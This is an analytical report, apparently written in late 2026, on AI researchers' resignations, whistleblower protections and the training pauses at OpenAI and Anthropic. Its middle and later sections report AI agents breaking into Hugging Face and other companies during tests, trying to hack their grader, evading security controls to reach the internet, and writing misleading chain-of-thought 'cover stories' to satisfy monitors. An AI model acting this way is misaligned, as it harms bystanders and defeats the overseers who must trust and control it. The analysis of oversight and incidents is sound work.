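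Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a treaty on superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports over 100 million views for Coxon's post, against 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's. More senior people had already made nearly the same argument, but Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen this time because it had turned against data centres earlier that year. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

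*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) connects the surge in attention both to Coxon and to the chief executives who called for a slowdown days later. Coxon may have hurried those executives, but he can't have given Amodei the idea, since Amodei had already signed the July letter.

More people spoke out that autumn. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, collected video testimonies in September. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October and urged AI companies to learn from safety experts in other industries, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

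### Whether to leave or stay

Benton says his former colleagues feel torn because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Resignations over safety can leave a company with fewer staff who would object to a dangerous run. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object. If ten of them resign and only one of their ten replacements would object, the company has 21 objectors left, and the next internal protest will be weaker. Discouraging recruits has the same drawback, because the people most likely to turn down a job on safety grounds are the ones a cautious outsider would want at the company.

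The effect of a refusal or resignation also depends on the person's job. Leike, Sharma and Benton worked on safety. When a safety researcher leaves, the training run doesn't slow down, but it loses someone who might have found a fault in it. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he withheld labour from the run itself, though one researcher among hundreds makes little difference. Refusals by the people who build the models should therefore slow a run more than refusals by safety staff, but most of the best-known public resignations have come from safety teams.

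Employees who stay keep their access, so they can notice that a training environment is carelessly connected to the internet and get it fixed the same afternoon. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction from Benton, leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character, and he later signed the July letter. Hubinger and Marks also showed that people can make alarming public statements without resigning, at least at Anthropic. Their statements were a weaker signal than Coxon's departure because the company tolerated them, but both men could go back to work on the problem the next day.

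The case for staying depends on people using that access to object, and Coxon doubts that most do. He told TIME that many colleagues agreed with him about the risks but had accepted the race as inevitable and decided to do their own work as safely as they could. If he is right, a resignation often removes caution that wasn't affecting the company's decisions. But he had already decided to leave, which gave him a reason to see it that way, and he would have had trouble noticing quiet objections that worked.

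Some researchers who leave one company take their caution to another. VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness in February 2026, two years after Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI presumably gained some of the caution that Anthropic lost. But a departure can also add a competitor to the race, as probably the most consequential one in the history of AI did. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

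The SDI physicists refused together and in advance. Many people signed the July letter, but they did not refuse to do any work, and the people who resigned did so one at a time. Several hundred researchers could instead promise to stop work if their company began a particular kind of training run without agreed safeguards, which would raise both $n$ and $q$. Managers would probably believe them, because frontier researchers can easily find other jobs. But if they go to a rival, it can train its own models faster, and the danger may not fall by much.

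## Public disclosure and whistleblower protection

Most of the employees who signed letters or resigned described their fears publicly without disclosing what they had seen. Jacob Coxon's post contained no test results, and Mrinank Sharma's confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing his internal documents. An insider can go further and give information to a regulator, who can investigate, to a legislator, who can demand documents, or to the press, which can embarrass the company into explaining itself.

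An insider's legal protection from retaliation depends mainly on whether the company has broken a law. If the company hides an accident it has a duty to report, most whistleblower laws protect an employee who tells the authorities. But the company may break no law by planning a training run that an employee thinks could produce a model nobody can control, and most of those laws don't cover warnings about lawful risks.

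Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the break-in at Hugging Face in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body beforehand that the model might escape its test environment.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. If they refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For some, this was most of what they owned. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

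Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He said publicly that he had refused, which alerted others to the agreement's existence. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause allowing it to do so. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, some of them signed by Altman. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

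This disclosure meets most of the tests of influence. OpenAI reversed its policy within days, Altman was plainly responding to the article, and no other cause is apparent. The case for influence is weakest on how much OpenAI sacrificed, because the company gave up a power that it claimed never to have used.

The demand that OpenAI drop its non-disparagement clause succeeded in large part because the company had to sacrifice little to meet it. It had several advantages that a demand to cancel a training run lacks. Dropping the clause delayed nothing, while keeping it would have angered staff and put off recruits. The journalist had documents, so nobody had to trust Kokotajlo's judgement about AI. Every employee with equity also had a personal reason to object, including those who thought the safety worries were nonsense.

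The agreements may also have been illegal. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the commission's rules by discouraging staff from reporting to it. Their complaint did not depend on showing that AI was dangerous.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

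1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish critics by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
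4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had already dropped its clause, and in July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, though not tied to equity. It said people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

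Progress on the second has been partial. OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report anonymously inside the company, and California now requires large developers to provide such a channel, but the process proposed in the letter would also reach regulators and independent experts. On the third, the signs are mixed. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic after making alarming statements in public, but OpenAI requires Apollo Research to involve the company if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo.

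No frontier developer is known to have adopted the fourth principle. Their reluctance is understandable, because each employee would decide whether the other processes had failed, and a wrong decision could give a rival valuable secrets. The signers tried to limit this risk by asking people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and to use an adequate anonymous process first where one existed. But if a training run were dangerous, the fourth principle would matter most of the four, because an employee can criticise her company in general terms under the first three, but the evidence that would convince an outsider is usually confidential.

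### What the law protects in December 2026

Whistleblower laws make it harder for a company to punish an employee for speaking to certain people about certain subjects, but they don't let anyone veto a training run.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Must a law have been broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | A breach of almost any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Yes, or the employee must reasonably believe so |
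| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Not for a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | No |
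| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, federal) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, the employer | No |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and some others | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The employer, authorities, and the public in limited cases | Usually |

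A researcher in San Francisco who works on pre-training might conclude that her company's next training run is too dangerous, even though the company has published everything it must and followed its own safety framework.

California's general whistleblower law doesn't help her. It protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal, or who refuse to do something illegal (Smith, 2026). Because the run is legal, the law protects neither her warning nor a refusal to work on the run. That would change if the company had misled the public about the danger. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so any employee could report such a statement to the authorities as a breach of law.

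SB 53 also protects warnings about risks that break no law, but an employee who gives such a warning may not be covered. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, if either hurts someone. A member of the safety team should qualify, but a pre-training researcher might not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide how broadly the definition applies.

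If she does qualify, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers developing a model as well as releasing it, so it can apply to a training run. But nobody can calculate the expected deaths from a run that hasn't started, and LawAI worries that such a high threshold will deter people from reporting.

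A whistleblower's remedies are fairly strong on paper. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, once an employee shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a large developer would have much more to fear from a lawsuit by the employee.

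SB 53's internal channel could bring the researcher's warning to people who can act on it. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, tell them every month what it has done, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. However, LawAI points out that the company may be able to work out who wrote a report, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. A training run could also end before the directors next receive reports.

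Outside the company, she could write to California's attorney general, and the law would protect her for doing so. But LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

She would do better in New York, where the general labour law covers dangers to public health or safety even if no law has been broken, and where harm to one person can be enough. She would usually have to try in good faith to tell her employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois also extended its whistleblower law to cover substantial and specific dangers in 2025.

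The proposed federal act fits her case best. In a separate analysis of the bill, LawAI considers protection for warnings about lawful dangers to be its most important feature. The complication for her is that the bill defines a violation as the company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so she would be safest if she objected internally first and the company went ahead without addressing her objection. If the company retaliated, she could get back her job and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

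Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later backed it. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes Grassley's attempt in late September 2026 to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In July, however, the Senate failed to agree to begin debating that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the proposal does not pass in either form before this Congress ends in early January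 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Federal law could also remove whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the largest models, came out of a package that would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The package's original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on AI employees would depend on which provisions survived.

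In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office has a secure channel for anonymous reports. A researcher who reports a training run would have to argue that it breaks the Act or defeats its purpose. She might succeed, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, which probably couldn't stop an American employer from dismissing her in San Francisco.

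The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act might also help an employee of Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. The Act may protect staff of listed companies when they report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee who believed that Anthropic had deceived investors about the danger of a training run could report that deception under the Act, but not the danger by itself.

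Outside evaluators have less protection than employees in California because SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation, even though embedded evaluators may soon know as much about a training run as the safety staff do. The federal bill covers contractors, but it defines an employer partly as someone who pays the covered person for work. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes its staff independent but might also exclude them from the bill's protection.

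### What unnamed insiders told Axios

In November 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic warned through the press about models that the public had never seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

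The sources said that models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading "cover story" in the chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that something close to this might happen. Mills doesn't report how often it happened or whether the developers had trained on the reasoning directly, so the account doesn't show which possible cause was responsible.

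Another debate was whether companies should keep their best models internal and give outsiders only limited access through products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. That is right, because unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Keeping models internal would also make disclosure by staff more important, because outside researchers could no longer find faults by testing a released product.

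Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to an earlier delay in pre-training for security reasons. Six days later, it announced that it was postponing its next pre-training run. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. As Mills reports the replies, neither company denied that the models had been hard to control. Several employees also said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article gives no response from executives to this allegation.

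The account is hard to weigh because its sources are anonymous. Some worked outside the two companies, and readers can't tell how many were employees, how many had seen the tests themselves, or how many wanted training to stop. If there were 24 sources and all were employees, they would be about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article is poor evidence of what most staff think. Like the signers of a letter, the sources probably share some errors, so two dozen of them may provide no more evidence than a few independent sources would, especially if they had heard about the same few tests from the same colleagues.

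But anonymity may have made the sources franker. When Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers softened their words for the press but expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The sources were probably also risking their jobs, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent. The nonprofit AIWI wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

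The truth of the most important claims doesn't depend on how many people made them. An embedded evaluator with access to the records could check whether a model wrote a false account of its reasoning in a particular test. Mills gave such evaluators, and any legislator with the power to demand documents, a good idea of what to look for.

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". If the employees spoke to Congress, their legal protection would be uncertain. SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI thinks this phrase may not include members of Congress. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, but only if it concerns suspected violations of the law. The proposed federal act would protect employees who warn Congress about the danger, even if they don't suspect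 a violation.

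## Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding back parts of their work since the summer, and Anthropic had probably decided by October to delay training. The Axios article about insiders' fears, published six days before Anthropic announced the delay, therefore probably did not cause it. Several other explanations fit the dates.

### What the companies stopped

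| When | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in; announced 18 August | OpenAI: some frontier RL training, including some for Astra | Two weeks | To secure its training systems | Training outside the pause |
| From late July | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | To improve alignment and security | Lower-risk training |
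| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls | Not stated | Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Astra work that met the controls |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Several weeks | To raise the safety and security bar for the training environment | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| Late September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date given | A model had got around security controls and reached the internet | Safety and security work |
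| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| November to at least January | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Other research, and existing products |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Not stated | To let safety measures keep up | Existing products |

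On 1 September, OpenAI had restarted its large training run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic described its summer halts in a 31 August post, and Reuters reported the Astra pause of 7 August.

The September pause was the broadest, but it is unclear how long it lasted. Altman and Brockman mention it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, without saying when it ended. By then, OpenAI had arranged for METR to look for bad behaviour in its largest RL run, so large-scale training had probably restarted or was about to.

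The report that Anthropic paused releases comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The article also says Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its best ones, so the pause was either very recent or limited to something more advanced.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in counted as evidence

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. They had been taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

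In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him that AI development must slow down. One was the break-in, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He described the agents in the break-in as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program that graded it. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his judgement, and nobody has tested it.

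The break-in made it much harder to believe that models misbehave only in artificial set-ups that researchers design to catch them out, or that a model can't hurt outsiders before its release. It also undermined any assumption that the developer would be the first to notice such an attack, because the victim noticed this one first.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists later disclosures that made it less likely that OpenAI had been unusually careless. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta disclosed that Muse had hacked another company. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Gemini's break-ins came before the one at Hugging Face, but in July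 the public and probably most other developers didn't know about them.

People disagree about what these incidents prove. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto, a newsletter writer, leaves open whether they show uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Either is a reason to pause training, but for very different lengths of time. Engineers can fix a badly isolated test environment in weeks. If the deeper fault is that models will attack bystanders to get a better score, no one knows how long a fix will take. OpenAI paused for two weeks, which was long enough to fix a test environment. OpenAI also used the time for more alignment training, and Astra then did much better than its predecessor on a test modelled on the break-in.

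### The warnings of the same months

| Date | Warning | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause mechanism | Companies need a way to slow down together |
| 28 July | Staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | Government should support tools for pacing AI |
| 6 September | Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind" | No laboratory can keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
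| 8 September | Coxon's resignation | The companies are gambling with people's lives |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Capabilities must improve more slowly |
| 22 November | Pachocki's essay "Perplexity and Intelligence" | Developers should agree on limits |
| 24 November | Anonymous sources in Axios | Unreleased models may be too unsafe to release |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay; Altman and Brockman's essay | Laws and shared standards should govern the pace |

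Many of these authors were insiders. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. When a chief executive publishes a warning and then delays a training run, the warning may only describe what he already planned to do. Evidence that the warning changed someone else's mind would be more useful.

Amodei gave part of the explanation in September, when he wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, changes in the models persuaded him rather than the 2023 letter, though earlier warnings may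 have made the danger easier for him to recognise.

The July staff letter came too late to explain the companies' first reactions. By 28 July OpenAI had acknowledged the break-in and moved to contain its agents. OpenAI says only that its two-week pause came after the break-in, so the pause may have started before the letter. Anthropic's late-July halts may also have started before it. The other steps in the table of pauses came after the letter.

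### Applying the tests of influence

By the four tests, there is only weak evidence that warnings caused OpenAI's two-week pause and the delay to its largest RL run. The pauses followed the letter or came at about the same time, but the break-in is an obvious alternative cause, and it is the one OpenAI cited. OpenAI did give up several weeks of training. Google's models had also broken into companies, and Google isn't known to have paused, so an incident doesn't automatically lead to a pause. But every developer that had such an incident had also been warned, so comparing developers can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings. Anthropic's summer halts seem similarly hard to attribute to warnings, since they coincided with its discovery that Claude had hacked three organisations.

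OpenAI paused Astra on 7 August under the rule on Critical models in its April 2025 framework, because it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. After further tests, the company confirmed that it had. In one test, built from 20 recently disclosed software flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits OpenAI's own testing and "insights from external experts" for improvements to the rules. Outside experts may therefore have contributed to the pause through rules published 16 months earlier, although it is impossible to tell which of them influenced the rule on Critical models.

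The September pause is harder to explain by the incident alone. Lotz reports that OpenAI acted after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. That sounds milder than hundreds of agents attacking another company, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In the summer, it had paused only some of its training.

OpenAI had evidently become more cautious. In the previous three weeks, Pachocki had published his first essay, Coxon had resigned to enormous publicity, and Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself. But OpenAI's models had also become more capable since July, and the company had tightened its rules and just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. The warnings may well have made OpenAI more willing to pause, but none is known to have caused the pause, and OpenAI cited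 only its own security problem.

Expert judgement inside a company probably had its clearest effect on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the release over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety tests. These are the same explanation, since the researchers had the test results to point to. OpenAI gave up an October release. A fair comparison is GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family, which OpenAI had begun releasing in early September after better results. However, the decision to halt a release doesn't show that researchers could have stopped the training that produced GPT-6.1.

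### When Anthropic decided on its delay

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month, according to a Hindustan Times report citing Reuters. Amodei announced the delay five weeks later. The Indian Express article *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) also reports a delay over security concerns.

The two reported delays are probably the same delay. Both concern the pre-training of a new model, "more than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks", and protecting the model's weights from theft is a reason in both. But Anthropic might have delayed the run twice, first to November and then to January, for a total delay of at least ten weeks. The original start date would settle this, but neither news report gives it.

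If there was only one delay, Anthropic decided on it before METR's report on acceleration, the midterm elections, Pachocki's proposal for limits and the Axios article, so none of these can have caused it. The Hugging Face break-in, the July letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay may still have influenced the decision.

Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's actions give reason to believe him. A company responding to an emergency would normally act at once, but Anthropic delayed a run that hadn't started. It also used the time for general improvements, moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects and starting to set up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News.

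Even so, Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. If Anthropic followed that advice, the break-in contributed to the delay even though no particular incident prompted it. Amodei also had a reason to stress that the delay was voluntary, because a forced stop would have alarmed shareholders more. Most likely, nothing new had gone wrong at Anthropic, but the summer's incidents had changed what its leaders considered adequate.

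The prospectus gives a narrower reason for the delay than Amodei does. It cites only the need to protect weights and other intellectual property, while he also spoke of alignment and of holding the company to a higher standard. Lawyers check a prospectus closely, so its reason deserves more credence. The weights are also the company's most valuable asset, so Anthropic might have protected them even if nobody had ever warned about losing control of AI.

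### Google, Meta and xAI

No clear public report shows that Google, Meta or xAI paused training in the same months. A company can pause quietly, and Anthropic's delay might have stayed secret until the end of November if it hadn't been selling shares. But the three companies kept launching models. 9to5Mac reported xAI's release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August, when OpenAI was still holding back its largest RL run. On 30 September, days after OpenAI's broad pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google. Meta came closest to joining the pauses. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but the delay affected the model's release rather than its training.

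All five companies had heard the same warnings, and at least four of them had models that broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that paused training, had the largest numbers of staff sign the July letter, with nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees and over 3% of OpenAI's signing. They were also technically ahead of the other three. A leading company can delay for a few weeks and still be in front, and it has more reason to delay because its models are the first to become dangerous. With only two companies in the group, it isn't possible to tell whether their staff or their lead mattered more.

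Public support for the warnings did not always lead a company to pause. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto, but neither company paused training.

### Weighing the explanations

The incidents are the strongest explanation for the pauses. They happened just before the summer pauses and the September one, and the companies cited them and used part of the pauses to repair what had failed. But the incidents don't explain why Google's earlier break-ins, in May, had no comparable effect.

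Internal thresholds explain the Astra delay in August, but they do not explain Anthropic's actions well, because in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Altman thought such frameworks were out of date. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says that they had focused on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any frontier RL run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

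Direct evidence of staff pressure is hard to find except in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody is known to have refused to work on a run until the company paused it. Staff may have had a larger indirect effect through recruitment. Amodei says in his second essay that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi thinks this usually does good, but points out that someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice just to please. Either way, a delay helps a company recruit people who care about safety. In the model of delay, this is part of $D$, what a developer saves by not driving people away.

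A company's reputation matters to investors as well as recruits. Alberto mentions the reading that Amodei's September essay was "a marketing ploy" before Anthropic sold shares. The timing fits, but in October Anthropic disclosed the delay in its risk factors and said such delays could reduce revenue and help competitors, a warning unlikely to attract investors. thezvi even thought the prospectus played down both the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety. OpenAI had less to gain from such marketing when it paused in September, because Altman was signalling that it wouldn't list its shares that year.

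No law required any of the pauses, though the prospect of a law may have mattered more in November than in the summer. The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* places Pachocki's proposal in the context of the Democrats' midterm victories, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose its own version early. This motive explains the proposals better than the pauses, since most of the pauses came before the elections.

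The best-documented reasons are weight security for Anthropic's delay and incidents for OpenAI's pauses. The public warnings probably made both companies quicker to stop when a problem arose, but no pause can be traced to a public warning alone.

### Waiting 14 days before using a new model for research

Amodei described Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggested that a future law initially set a minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

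The wait slows research only to the extent that the new model would have been better at research than the old one, because the old model can go on helping in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes capability research $g$ times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of $w$ days, the old model does work that the new one could have done in $w/g$ days, so each new model sets the company back by

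$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days. If $g = 1.5$, which is an invented figure, a 14-day wait costs about 5 days per model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days costs 20 to 30 days. If $g = 3$, the same waits cost about 9 days and 40 to 60 days. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up most, which is what a limit on recursive self-improvement ought to do. It also gives staff time to find faults in a model before the model helps to design its successor.

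The rule depends heavily on definitions. Someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and a company that improved its models in many small steps could argue that no single step did. Alignment research can also make a model more useful, so no sharp line separates the research that has to wait from the research that doesn't.

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers commit themselves to shared limits, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he fears AI could produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token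 that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI published its own figures, measured on code from inside the company that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives them:

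| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (assuming natural logarithms) | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, in OpenAI's expectation |

A limit on perplexity would apply to a training run more directly than most earlier proposals. Pre-training works by lowering perplexity, so a developer can watch it fall and stop before it reaches the limit. The limit would also be harder to evade than one on computing power, because a more efficient method that used fewer chips would still lower perplexity.

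Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Developers use different training and test data, so their figures aren't comparable yet, and Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that he does not solve this problem. A model can also become more capable by reasoning step by step, with no change in perplexity. This gap is serious because the 2026 break-ins involved agents that planned and acted, and better reasoning could make such agents more dangerous without bringing them closer to the limit.

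He didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He said developers should achieve certain things before crossing it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. No other developer had publicly agreed when Infobae published its report.

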